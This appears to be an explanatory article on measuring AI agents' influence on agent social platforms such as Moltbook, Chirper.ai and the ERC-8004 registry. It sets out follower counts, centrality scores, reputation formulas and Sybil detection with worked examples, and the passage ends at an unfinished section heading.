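# Measuring AI agents' influence over time with followers, centrality and reputation

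## What is recorded when AI agents follow, reply to and rate one another?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and can carry them out, such as publishing a post, answering a message or running a command. Since 2023, people have put large numbers of agents on social platforms built for agents, where they read one another's posts, comment, vote and follow. Researchers treat the records of these actions as a network, with a point for each agent and an arrow for each link between two agents. Network analysis, which developed through the study of human society and the web, includes measures for finding the most important points. Researchers can repeat these measurements each week to track how an agent's influence changes.

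Follower counts are hard to interpret because the same increase can have different causes. Suppose an agent has 40 followers on Monday and 900 on Friday. It may have sought the extra 860 by studying which titles draw votes, or by following hundreds of agents in the hope that they would follow back. Or it may have written one post that the site happened to put at the top of the feed. Its owner may have told it to gather followers, or typed the post by hand.

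An agent's influence is its position in the network, meaning its followers, its votes and the attention it gets from other agents. Influence-seeking is behaviour that an agent chooses because it expects to gain influence. A follower count helps measure influence, but identifying influence-seeking requires evidence about why the agent acted, which a list of followers doesn't provide. Both matter in practice, because an agent can mislead a large audience even if it never sought one.

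### Moltbook and Chirper.ai

Most of the field data come from Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. Agents post in topic forums called submolts, comment on posts, vote them up or down and follow one another, while humans are only supposed to watch. Each agent also has a score called karma, which is separate from its number of followers. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) describes karma as a cumulative reputation score.

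People run the agents on their own computers with a program called OpenClaw and then direct them to join Moltbook, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026), so there is a person behind every agent. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners. All had configured their agent personally and given it guidance or source material, though in very different amounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) argues that humans drove most of the posts that made the site famous, in which agents seemed to become religious or turn against humanity.

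Outsiders also cannot be sure that an account belongs to an agent. Ayan (2026) notes in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* that Moltbook does not verify this, so an account may be run by an autonomous agent, an agent directed by a human, or a human. In February 2026 the site introduced a puzzle to keep people out, but a person can have a language model solve it.

Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its co-founders, Schlicht and Ben Parr. Activity on the site had already fallen by then. By Ayan's count, comments peaked at 4.4 million on 5 February and posts at 371,221 on 9 February, when 96% of posts were transactional, mostly short commands for creating crypto tokens, with no expectation of a reply. Daily posts then fell to the low tens of thousands. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, followed the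 site until 31 July and found that comments had levelled off while posts kept declining.

Moltbook is still running, but nearly all of its active agents seem to have arrived in its first two months. Ayan had found 175,036 agents by 29 March. Four months later, Di Ciocco and colleagues counted 183,565 accounts that had ever posted or commented. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), in a version revised in October, reports about 185,000, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. The three crawls did not cover exactly the same material, so the differences between these counts are rough.

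Chirper.ai is older than Moltbook, and its agents act with less human involvement. According to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), it opened in April 2023 and had over 45,000 accounts within months. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) covers the year from May 2023 to April 2024, with about 70,000 agents and more than 140 million posts. A person writes a short description of the agent's identity and interests, and the platform runs the agent from then on. At each step, the platform prompts the agent to choose an action. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) lists the options as publishing a post, searching the web, looking up trending posts, liking or disliking, replying, following and unfollowing. So when one agent follows another on Chirper.ai, the model has chosen that action from a known list, whereas on Moltbook the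 agent's owner might have told it to.

### From an action to an arrow

On Moltbook, an agent's turn usually begins when OpenClaw activates the agent at a regular interval, called the heartbeat. OpenClaw then assembles a text for the language model from a description of the agent, instructions on how to behave, stored memories and material from the feed. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) inspected this software in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* and concluded that the assembled text largely determines what the agent writes. The model outputs an action, such as a comment, and OpenClaw sends it to Moltbook through the site's API, the interface that outside programs use to exchange data with it. Moltbook stores the comment with its author, its time and the post it belongs to.

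From such entries researchers build three different things.

The follow graph has an arrow from each agent to every agent it follows. In this graph, an agent's in-degree, the number of arrows that reach it, is its follower count, and its out-degree, the number of arrows that leave it, is its following count.

The interaction graph has an arrow from each agent to every agent it has replied to or commented on, weighted by the number of times it has done so. If agent *i* has left seven comments on agent *j*'s posts, the arrow from *i* to *j* has weight 7. A researcher can count the distinct agents that commented on *j*'s posts (the in-degree) or add up all their comments (the weighted in-degree). An agent that comments fifty times adds 1 to the in-degree and 50 to the weighted in-degree.

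The reputation scores form a plain table, with one number per agent and no arrows.

These three can disagree completely, even among three agents. Let B and C follow A, who has written one dull post. B asks questions, and A has answered them four times and C once. C posts jokes, which A and B upvote and never discuss. If each upvote adds one point of karma, the records might look like this:

| Agent | Followers | Distinct commenters | Comments received | Karma |
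|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Agent A ranks first in the follow graph, agent B in the interaction graph and agent C in the karma table. All three rankings are correct, but they record different acts, so which agent is the most influential depends on which act is used to measure influence.

Studies also differ in their rules for drawing arrows. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) draws an arrow whenever one agent replies to anything another has written. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) uses only comments made directly on a post, and points each arrow at the post's author. If X comments on Y's post and Z answers X, Z's answer adds an arrow from Z to X in Holtz's graph but is left out of the other. Figures from the two graphs are therefore not directly comparable, although both describe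 who responds to whom on the same site in its first two weeks.

Price and colleagues also built a network with no arrows, joining any two agents that had posted in the same submolt. Because so many agents post in the general forum, the network joined about 62% of all possible pairs. It is useful for finding communities but close to worthless for measuring who influences whom, since two agents can post in the same forum of thousands and never come across each other.

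### What outsiders can see

Chirper.ai's data include who follows whom, and *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* could date each follow. Nobody outside the company has equivalent data for Moltbook. A profile shows how many followers an agent has, but Holtz found that the API does not provide a full list of who follows whom. To collect even the follower totals, a researcher has to look up each agent by name. Ayan obtained detailed profiles for 166,540 of the 175,036 agents in that data set.

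Likewise, the API gives the number of votes on a post but not who cast them, as Price and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore can't tell from these data whether an agent's upvotes came from many different agents or from a small ring that votes for everything the agent posts, which makes deliberate manipulation of karma hard to detect.

Comments do show who wrote them, so most network studies of Moltbook use the interaction graph. But the early crawls are incomplete, and the missing comments come disproportionately from popular posts. Price and colleagues obtained at most 100 comments per post, so a post with 5,000 comments could contribute no more arrows than a post with 100, and the agents with the most popular posts lost the most in-degree. Holtz's limit was 1,000 comments per post and affected only a few posts. Ayan worked around the limit by requesting comments in several sort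 orders, but still captured only 78.8% of the comments the site reported, compared with 92.8% of posts.

A few posts from deleted accounts can distort measures of influence. In the data of Price and colleagues, 16 of 20,040 posts had no identifiable author, and those 16 had received 2,035,507 upvotes in total. The study left them out of its rankings of agents because treating them as one author's work would have overstated the inequality.

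None of these data sets records what agents read, so an agent that reads another's post and changes its behaviour without commenting produces no arrow. The public data also don't include the instructions that owners give their agents, so Price and colleagues make no claims about the intent behind what an account does.

### Inequality and chance

Studies of influence often ask how unevenly a population shares it. An agent's influence share is its fraction of the total, for example of all followers. To sum up all the shares in one number, researchers mostly use the Gini coefficient, which economists know from incomes. It is 0 when every agent has the same amount and nearly 1 when one agent has everything. With *n* agents holding amounts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is the sum of the differences between all pairs of agents, divided by *n* times the total:

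G = Σ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (*n* × total), with each pair counted once.

Suppose ten accounts each follow exactly one of four other agents, giving those agents 1, 1, 2 and 6 followers. The differences between the six pairs of agents are 0, 1, 5, 1, 5 and 4, which add up to 16. Dividing 16 by the number of agents times the number of follows (4 × 10) gives a Gini coefficient of 0.4. If one agent had all ten followers, the coefficient would be 30/40, or 0.75, the maximum for four agents. The maximum for *n* agents is 1 − 1/*n*, so it is very close to 1 in a population of thousands.

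The coefficient does not reflect which agent has the most followers. If the agent with six followers swaps places with one that has a single follower, G stays at 0.4 although the leader has changed. G also depends heavily on which agents the researcher includes. Adding four silent agents with no followers to the example raises it from 0.4 to 0.7, even though the other agents' follower counts stay the same. This problem arises on Moltbook, where the site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February 2026, while Price and colleagues, whose crawl could detect only accounts that had posted or commented, found 15,083 by 8 February.

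To judge whether a G of 0.4 is high, a researcher can compare it with a null model, which shows what the data would look like without the cause under study. For the four agents, the simplest null model has each of the ten accounts pick one of them at random. The followers cannot be split equally, because ten is not divisible by four, and chance adds further unevenness. The average G is about 0.26, and G is 0.4 or higher in roughly one run in six, so an agent with six of the ten followers may owe its lead to chance.

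Di Ciocco and colleagues used a null model of this kind for a different question, whether agents confine their comments to a few submolts. Their data contain 7,240 submolts. An agent that wrote five comments in five different submolts spread them as widely as it could, yet its Gini coefficient across submolts is above 0.999 because it did not comment in the other 7,235. The raw coefficient would make almost every agent look extremely narrow, so the researchers first rescaled it to start from the lowest value each agent could have reached. They then kept each agent's number of comments, distributed those comments at random over as many candidate submolts as the agent had comments (7,240 at most), and compared the real pattern with ten such random versions.

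Comparing data with a null model can rule out only the explanations built into that model. Random choice is a weak test for follower counts because it assumes that nobody can see who is already popular. Other models drop that assumption, such as preferential attachment, in which agents with many links are more likely to gain new ones. If an agent's lead is too large for random choice to explain, something besides luck contributed. It could be good posts, an early arrival, a place at the top of the feed, an energetic owner or the agent wanting followers.

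## What do follower counts and centrality scores measure?

A follower count weights every follower equally, whether it is the busiest agent on the site or an account that became inactive after an hour. Centrality scores use more of the network. Some give a link more weight when it comes from a prominent agent, others when it connects groups that have little other contact. These scores define importance differently, and on Moltbook they rank different agents highest.

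### How the scores work

In-degree, the number of agents that link to a given agent, is the simplest score. Researchers often divide it by N − 1, the highest possible value among N agents, to compare networks of different sizes.

Eigenvector centrality makes a link worth more when it comes from an agent with a high score. Each agent's score is proportional to the sum of the scores of the agents that link to it:

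x(i) = (1/λ) × Σ x(j), summed over every agent *j* that links to *i*

Here λ is a constant that makes the equations for all agents hold at once (the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, hence the name). The trouble is that an agent without followers scores zero, so it adds nothing to the scores of the agents it follows. A thousand new accounts with no followers could follow an agent without changing its score.

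PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages, avoids this by giving every agent a small base score. Each agent also splits its score among the agents it links to, so a follow from an agent that follows everyone is worth little:

PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(j)/out(j), summed over every agent *j* that links to *i*

In this formula, out(j) is the number of agents that *j* follows, and d, the damping factor, is usually 0.85. PageRank models a reader who wanders through the network. At each step, the reader moves with probability 0.85 to a random agent that the current agent follows, and otherwise jumps to a random agent in the whole network. If the current agent follows nobody, the reader always jumps. An agent's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends there in the long run, so the scores add up to 1.

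HITS, a method by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, gives each agent two scores. A good authority is an agent that good hubs link to, and a good hub is an agent that links to good authorities:

authority(i) = Σ hub(j), summed over every agent *j* that links to *i*

hub(i) = Σ authority(j), summed over every agent *j* that *i* links to

The calculation starts with every score at 1, alternates between the two formulas and rescales the scores after each step so that they add up to 1. A hub that links to fifty agents adds its full hub score to each of them instead of splitting it among them.

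Betweenness measures how often an agent lies on the shortest route between two others:

B(v) = Σ σ(s, t through v)/σ(s, t), summed over all pairs of other agents *s* and *t*

The denominator is the number of shortest routes from *s* to *t*, and the numerator is the number of those that pass through *v*. An agent with just two links can score very high if it is the only connection between two large groups.

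To find the k-core of a network, a researcher repeatedly removes every agent with fewer than k remaining links, usually ignoring their direction, until every agent left has at least k links to others that are left. An agent's core number is the largest k for which it belongs to the k-core. An agent with thousands of followers who have no other links has a core number of only 1.

### Five agents

Suppose B, C and D follow A, A follows E, and E follows B. No agent follows C or D. The scores are as follows, where betweenness is the number of ordered pairs of other agents (out of 12) whose shortest route passes through the agent.

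| Agent | Followers | Eigenvector | PageRank | Authority | Hub | Betweenness | Core number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0.333 | 0.295 | 0 | 0.333 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.030 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.030 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0.333 | 0.312 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

E has a third of A's followers but nearly the same PageRank, because its only follower is A, the highest-ranked agent. C and D have no followers, so they get only the base score of 0.15/5 = 0.03. B, C and D follow only A, so their scores are not divided among other agents, and A gets 0.03 + 0.85 × (0.295 + 0.03 + 0.03) = 0.332. E gets 0.03 + 0.85 × 0.332 = 0.312. B, whose only follower is E, gets 0.03 + 0.85 × 0.312 = 0.295.

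E scores 0.312 because A follows nobody else. If A also followed C, A would split its score between C and E, and E's score would drop to 0.194 without E losing a follower. A's own score would rise to 0.386, because C follows A and would pass most of its gain back to A.

C and D have eigenvector centrality scores of zero and don't affect the other scores. Only A, E and B, which form a loop from A to E to B and back to A, have nonzero scores, and all three are equal.

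HITS gives E an authority score of zero even though its follower, A, is the most popular agent. E's authority depends on A's hub score, and A's popularity raises only A's authority score. After the first step, A's authority is three times E's. B, C and D then get hub scores three times A's, so the ratio of A's authority to E's rises to 9 to 1 in the next round, then 27 to 1, and E's share approaches zero. In a large network, the same thing happens to any group of agents outside the heaviest cluster of hubs and authorities. C and D, which nobody follows, share the top hub score with B.

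### Commenters and authors on Moltbook

Price and colleagues calculated most of these scores for Moltbook's first twelve days, using both of their networks. They built the comment graph from 192,410 comments. The co-participation graph joins agents that posted in the same submolt.

About 1% of the arrows in the comment graph have a counterpart in the opposite direction. This share, called the reciprocity, is very low, but it would be only about 0.055% if the same number of arrows joined agents at random.

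The 20 best hubs and the 20 best authorities have no agent in common. Price and colleagues interpret this as strong role specialisation, with some agents giving attention and others getting it, but part of it comes from their rule for drawing arrows. Every arrow runs from an agent who commented to an agent who posted, and nearly three quarters of the accounts only posted or only commented. FiverrClawOfficial wrote 2,480 comments and no posts, so its authority score had to be zero however many agents replied to its comments.

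PageRank had a correlation of 0.798 with in-degree, the number of distinct commenters. This is usually read to mean that in-degree accounts for about 64% of the variation in PageRank, so the simple count would have been enough for many purposes. The two agents with the highest PageRank had almost the same score per commenter. The agent eudaemon_0 had a PageRank of 0.0057 with 423 commenters, and Senator_Tommy had 0.0041 with 288 commenters.

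eudaemon_0 had commented on the posts of 401 agents, and Senator_Tommy on those of 12. Neither in-degree nor PageRank directly reflects this difference, because both depend on incoming arrows. An agent with a given audience gets the same score whether it attracted that audience by commenting on hundreds of others' posts or the audience came unprompted.

The authority ranking reverses their order. Senator_Tommy's authority score is 0.046, more than six times eudaemon_0's 0.007, even though Senator_Tommy had fewer commenters. This is probably because HITS and PageRank treat mass commenters in opposite ways. In PageRank, an agent that comments on everyone splits its score among so many authors that each comment adds almost nothing. Commenting on many popular authors gives the same agent a high hub score in HITS, so its comments count for more than anyone else's. One account, KirillBorovkov,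 held nearly a quarter of the total hub score. Price and colleagues also weighted the arrows by number of comments, so a few such accounts commenting repeatedly on Senator_Tommy's posts would be enough to produce its lead.

### What counts as a link

The co-participation graph gives another set of leaders altogether. In it, a single post in the general forum links an agent to thousands of others. Price and colleagues considered three ways of weighting the links. If k agents have posted in a submolt, a simple count adds 1 to the link between each pair of them. Adding 1/(k − 1) instead gives each agent a total of 1 from that submolt, and adding 2/(k(k − 1)) gives the whole submolt a total of 1. The difference is enormous when forums vary in size:

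| Weight added per pair | Per pair, 5 agents | Per pair, 5,000 agents | Whole submolt, 5 agents | Whole submolt, 5,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12,497,500 |
| 1/(k − 1) | 0.25 | 0.0002 | 2.5 | 2,500 |
| 2/(k(k − 1)) | 0.1 | 0.00000008 | 1 | 1 |

With the simple count, one forum of 5,000 agents outweighs a million forums of five. Price and colleagues mostly used a weight of 1/(k − 1), which limits the general forum's dominance but still lets several shared submolts add up. For the rankings, they dropped the weaker links and counted the rest equally.

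The ten agents with the most links then have almost the same number, with the tenth at 98% of the first. Betweenness scores differ far more. CooperK_bot's score is twice that of the second agent and five times that of the third. Four agents are in the top ten for both links and betweenness. No agent in either top ten is among the 20 with the highest PageRank in the comment graph, and eudaemon_0 is in neither top ten.

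An agent can reach the top of the co-participation ranking by posting in the right places, even if no one reacts to it. The graph also depends heavily on large submolts. When Price and colleagues left out submolts with more than 100 members, it shrank from 10,191 agents and about 32 million links to 804 agents and 3,368 links.

### The same agents under other rules

Most other early studies of Moltbook used Holtz's wider rule, which includes replies to comments. Two examples are *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026). Hou and Ji found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

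| Study | Data until | Replies to comments included | Agents | Arrows | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 31 January | Yes | 5,981 | 70,145 | 19.7% |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | 4 February | Yes | 22,021 | 209,504 | 12.9% |
| Price and colleagues, early part | 3 February | No | 7,481 | 46,757 | 0.8% |
| Price and colleagues, full period | 8 February | No | 14,067 | 109,032 | 1.0% |

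Reciprocity differs between 12.9% and 0.8% partly because Price and colleagues' graph leaves out authors' answers underneath comments, which is where they usually reply to commenters. The dates cannot explain the gap, since both figures describe roughly the same days.

The measured links also depend on how much of the site a dataset covers, because a missing comment can make a mutual link look one-sided. Li, Ma and colleagues had 122,438 posts by 4 February, six times as many as Price and colleagues had by 8 February. When Price and colleagues tried to get past the limit of 100 comments per post, the site often returned the same comments again. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia later paged through the comments and recovered nearly all of them, except in very large discussions.

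With the fuller data and the wider rule, the contrast between the two leading agents mostly disappears. Senator_Tommy now has 643 agents responding to it and has responded to 300, so the ratio falls from 24:1 to about 2:1. It had seemed to ignore the agents that responded to it largely because the first graph left out most of its responses. eudaemon_0 has 1,244 incoming arrows and 2,368 outgoing ones. It still has the highest PageRank, but Senator_Tommy drops to sixth, and only three of the top ten in Li, Ma and colleagues' graph are in the top 20 in Price and colleagues' graph. MoltReg, an account offering tools for connecting to Moltbook, is second in one ranking and missing from the other.

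The highest betweenness score belongs to FinallyOffline, the account of a culture publication, which had commented on or replied to 16,766 of the 22,021 agents. No agent had more than 16,879 incoming and outgoing arrows in total, so at most 113 agents had responded to FinallyOffline. Editor-in-Chief, an account of the same publication, ranks third. Across all agents, betweenness correlated at 0.875 with out-degree but only 0.410 with in-degree. An agent could therefore rank as a "bridge" on Moltbook by commenting on many others, even if few responded.

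The k-core has a similar weakness. Li, Ma and colleagues found a core of 140 agents, including FinallyOffline and Editor-in-Chief, that each had at least 49 links to others in the core. Outgoing links count as much as incoming ones, so membership shows that an agent is heavily involved in the activity but gives little information about who pays attention to it.

How unequal Moltbook looks also depends on which links are counted and which score is used. In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) built three graphs from 30 days of data. One joins agents that acted on the same post within minutes of each other, one uses agents' links to posts, and one uses their activity in submolts. The top 1% hold 46%, 58% and 65% of all betweenness in these graphs, respectively, but only 12%, 10% and 9% of all links. The submolt graph is the most concentrated by betweenness but the least concentrated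 by number of links. The study also gives the top 1% shares of 0.02% or less for eigenvector centrality. These figures must contain an error, because the top 1% on any score hold at least 1% of the total.

Mukherjee and colleagues also list the X account linked to each agent. They list the account of Moltbook's founder, Schlicht, for all ten agents whose posts drew the most discussion, including eudaemon_0, Ronin and MoltReg. This may be a placeholder and not a sign of ownership, since the profile of Delamain, one of the ten, names someone called Jov as its partner. If the links are genuine, the person who ran the site owns several of the agents with the highest PageRank scores.

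Researchers also have to choose how long a link lasts. Most of these graphs keep an arrow for the whole period once an agent has commented. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) also built a new graph for each day and calculated PageRank in it. The top-ranked agents varied from day to day, which a single ranking for the whole period cannot show.

### Choosing a score

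Follower count and in-degree are the obvious measures of reach, meaning how many agents might see or respond to what an agent writes. But both need a baseline. In Holtz's data, the median agent had received replies from six others but had replied to only one. A few very active accounts were replying to nearly everyone, so having six responders was ordinary and not evidence of an audience.

Passing comments don't inflate follower counts, but the counts can miss much of an agent's audience. Moltbook's feed can rank posts by votes, so a post can reach agents that don't follow its author. In the small sample of *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, follower counts correlated at 0.43 with karma and 0.25 with number of posts. The paper concludes that agents choose to follow those with a proven record. That may be true, but arriving early or appearing at the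 top of the feed could raise both karma and follower counts.

PageRank is the best of these scores for finding out whether influential agents endorse another agent, because it discounts mass commenters and still counts newcomers. Eigenvector centrality works poorly on networks with so few mutual links. The same paper found that most agents had an eigenvector score near zero and inferred that a small elite drives the platform. But its network of fewer than 400 agents splits into 366 groups within which agents can reach one another by following the direction of the links, so it has hardly any loops. If the eigenvector calculation also followed that direction, most agents would have scored close to zero however important they were.

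PageRank also measures endorsement only if the links are endorsements. A follow is plausibly an endorsement, but a comment can just as well be an objection or an advertisement. Researchers studying Moltbook usually have only the comment graph, so a high PageRank there means that an agent gets attention from other agents that get attention.

Betweenness should capture brokerage, the carrying of information between groups, but FinallyOffline shows why it needs to be checked against in-degree. A simpler measure, the number of submolts in which an agent comments, has the same problem. Price and colleagues found that 63% of commenters stayed in one submolt, while PedroFuenmayor commented in 250. Nearly all of PedroFuenmayor's activity fell within a few hours of the day, which suggests a program running on a schedule. It had plenty of opportunity to carry ideas between submolts. Finding out whether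 it did would require comparing what it wrote in one submolt with what it had read in the others, then checking whether anyone there took up those ideas.

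## What does a reputation score measure, and how can it be distorted?

A platform or protocol calculates a reputation score from many votes or ratings. Unlike a follow or a comment, which one agent directs at another, the score depends on a formula as well as on what agents think of one another. Moltbook adds up votes, the agent registry ERC-8004 averages ratings, and the EigenTrust algorithm passes trust from one participant to the next.

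### Totals, averages and passed-on trust

Karma is a total, so it rewards volume. A thousand posts with one upvote each earn an agent as much karma as one post with a thousand upvotes, and an agent that stops posting keeps its score. Downvotes could correct this, but agents rarely use them. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) counted 3,156,630 upvotes and 19,340 downvotes on the 1.3 million posts they collected from Moltbook's first 40 days. High karma doesn't show that an agent is trustworthy. The ten accounts that wrote the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material, according to the study's classifier, had 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes.

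Averaging ratings keeps an agent from scoring higher just because it has more of them, but an average of only a few ratings is unreliable. For example, an agent with a single rating of 100 ranks above one with five hundred ratings that average 95.

Totals and averages also treat all voters alike, including an account that someone opened a minute ago. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to the opinions of participants who are themselves trusted. Each agent *i* first subtracts its bad dealings with agent *j* from its good ones, which gives s(i,j). It then sets negative results to zero and divides by the total:

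c(i,j) = max(s(i,j), 0) / Σ max(s(i,k), 0), summed over every agent *k*

Each agent therefore hands out exactly one unit of trust, however many ratings it gives. An agent with no good dealings gives its unit to the pre-trusted peers, a few participants whom the designers trust from the start. The algorithm then updates all the scores again and again until they stop changing:

new t(j) = (1 − a) × Σ c(i,j) × t(i) + a × p(j), summed over every agent *i*

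Here t(i) is the current score of agent *i*, and a is a constant between 0 and 1. For ordinary agents, p(j) is 0. For pre-trusted peers, it is an equal share of 1. The formula is PageRank, except that only the pre-trusted peers receive a base score.

Suppose P is the only pre-trusted peer and a is 0.15. P has had three good dealings with A and one with B, while A and B have dealt only with P. X and Y are fake accounts that praise only each other. P ends up with about 0.54 of all trust, A with 0.34 and B with 0.11. X and Y get nothing, because no trust reaches them. Ordinary PageRank would give them 0.2 each, and their owner could increase their combined share by registering more accounts.

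One mistake by a trusted agent is enough to break this protection. If B has one good dealing with P and one with X, X's score rises to 0.13 and Y's to 0.11, while B's score is 0.09. X and Y pass trust only to each other, so their combined score is nearly three times B's.

EigenTrust also requires someone to choose the pre-trusted peers. Kamvar and colleagues suggested choosing a network's first few members, who have little reason to harm it. The algorithm also requires data on who rated whom, so outsiders can't apply it to Moltbook's votes.

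### ERC-8004, a public registry of agents

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed public registries on a blockchain, where agents from different organisations could look one another up before doing business. One registry holds identities, another holds ratings from clients, and a third is for independent checks of an agent's work. The system opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, the day after Moltbook's launch, and within days on the blockchains BNB Smart Chain and Base.

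In the first draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an agent that accepted a job authorised the client to rate it. A later draft kept this rule and set a scale from 0 to 100, but warned that fake accounts could still inflate an agent's reputation. In the version now in use, anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate it with almost any number, positive or negative. Whoever looks up an agent decides which reviewers to include in the average.

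Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all the records on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. But only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared a service. The third registry was not yet running. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) also leaves out this registry because it held too few records to study.

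The ratings measure very different things. Some are marks out of 100 or out of 5, while others are yes-or-no answers or an agent's revenue in dollars. Even ratings with the same label can use different scales, so their average has no clear meaning. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came without evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, 93.8% of the reviewers had never made the kind of transfer needed to pay an agent in USDC, a digital dollar.

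Ratings are also cheap to fake. The median cost of submitting one was between 5 and 6 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. A single extreme rating can move an agent's average to any value. Even if the registry capped ratings at 100, one more rating of 100 would raise the median agent's average to 90.

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil accounts (multiple accounts that one party controls and presents as separate) by tracing which account first sent money to each reviewer. They flagged reviewers that shared a first funder, then recalculated every agent's score without those reviewers.

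| Blockchain | Ratings | Reviewers | Reviewers flagged | Ratings flagged | Rated agents left without any rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 618 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 29,444 | 76 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 122,798 | 3,073 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 reviewers thus wrote nearly all the ratings.

Sharing a first funder is suspicious but doesn't prove common control. Cryptocurrency exchanges send money to thousands of unrelated customers, often from ordinary accounts, and the rule that Xiong and colleagues describe excludes only smart contracts as funders. But they also found other signs of automation, such as groups of reviewers that gave the same marks and labels to long lists of agents.

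Among agents that also had other ratings, ratings from flagged reviewers raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Someone promoting an agent would be unlikely to rate it low, so many of the flagged ratings probably come from a few programs that rate everything in bulk.

### Do agents with more karma have more followers?

If karma measured an agent's standing among other agents, agents with more karma should usually have more followers. Zerhoudi and colleagues found practically no correlation between the two on Moltbook (0.001), whereas *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* found a correlation of 0.43.

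Zerhoudi and colleagues had 108,490 profiles from a crawl that ran from 27 January to 9 March, while the other study had 3,050 posts and fewer than 400 agents in its network. The other study gives no collection dates, but it mentions Meta's purchase of Moltbook, so its data are probably later. It also doesn't explain how outliers were handled.

In the larger sample, the median agent has 1 karma, while the top account has about 235,000 with only four posts. The top five accounts hold 551,000, more than a sixth of all the karma. A few such outliers can dominate the correlation between karma and follower count, because the usual coefficient multiplies each agent's distance from the average karma by its distance from the average follower count.

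A single agent with very high karma can greatly weaken the correlation between karma and followers. Mukherjee and colleagues list both figures for the ten most active agents in MoltGraph, their data set of Moltbook activity, and the correlation is 0.56. Adding an eleventh agent with 235,000 karma and an average number of followers would cut it to 0.02. A rank correlation, which uses only each agent's place in the two rankings, would fall much less, from 0.79 to 0.72.

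The smaller study probably included no such accounts. The top five wrote about 50 of the 1.3 million posts in the larger crawl, so a random sample of 3,050 posts would have roughly a one in nine chance of including any of those 50.

Other results from Zerhoudi and colleagues also suggest that karma and followers are related for most agents. An author's karma was the best predictor of whether a post got any response, and the author's follower count was almost as good. Both would be unlikely to predict the same thing so well if they were unrelated.

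The relationship may also have become stronger over time. Until 25 February, Moltbook instructed agents to be very selective about whom they followed. Around 1 March, it added upvoting to the checklist that agents fetch from the site. Most of the larger crawl covers the period before these changes, when agents had little reason to follow others or upvote.

The two results can probably both be right, but neither is a good guide to the typical agent. A few extreme accounts could have produced the 0.001. The 0.43 comes from a small sample collected by an AI agent, and the paper warns that the agent may have introduced errors. It's also unclear whether the calculation counted each author once or once per post, which would give prolific authors more weight. Calculating the rank correlation in both data sets would be a good way to settle the question.

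*Form Without Function* also gives inconsistent figures for inequality. The Gini coefficient for karma is 0.966 in the main text, but 0.935 in the caption of the inequality chart and in the section's summary. For upvotes totaled by agent, it is 0.901 in the text and 0.931 in the caption. Leaving out inactive agents would lower both coefficients, so it can't explain why the karma figure is higher in the text while the upvote figure is higher in the caption. All of these values mean that a small minority of agents holds nearly all the karma or upvotes. The caption also gives a correlation of 0.089 between karma and activity, apparently among the 20 agents with the most karma, but the corresponding figure in the text is 0.050.

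### Votes that don't add up

The top account cannot have earned its 235,000 karma from its four posts in the crawl. No post in the crawl had more than 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could have brought in at most 31,432. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the leading accounts' karma was allocated from outside rather than earned by taking part.

Faulty vote counting could also be the explanation, because Moltbook's early totals look wrong too. The 16 authorless posts that Price and colleagues left out of their rankings averaged about 127,000 upvotes each, far more than the number of active accounts in that crawl. Either a huge number of silent accounts voted, or the site counted some votes many times.

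Many of these votes later disappeared. The average scores in *Agents in the Wild* (2026) imply a total of about 8.5 million points for 137,485 early posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose crawl ended later, found almost ten times as many posts but only 3.2 million upvotes. The site may have deleted posts or corrected their vote counts without adjusting the authors' karma, which would leave some agents with high karma and no visible reason for it.

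### Many accounts, few people

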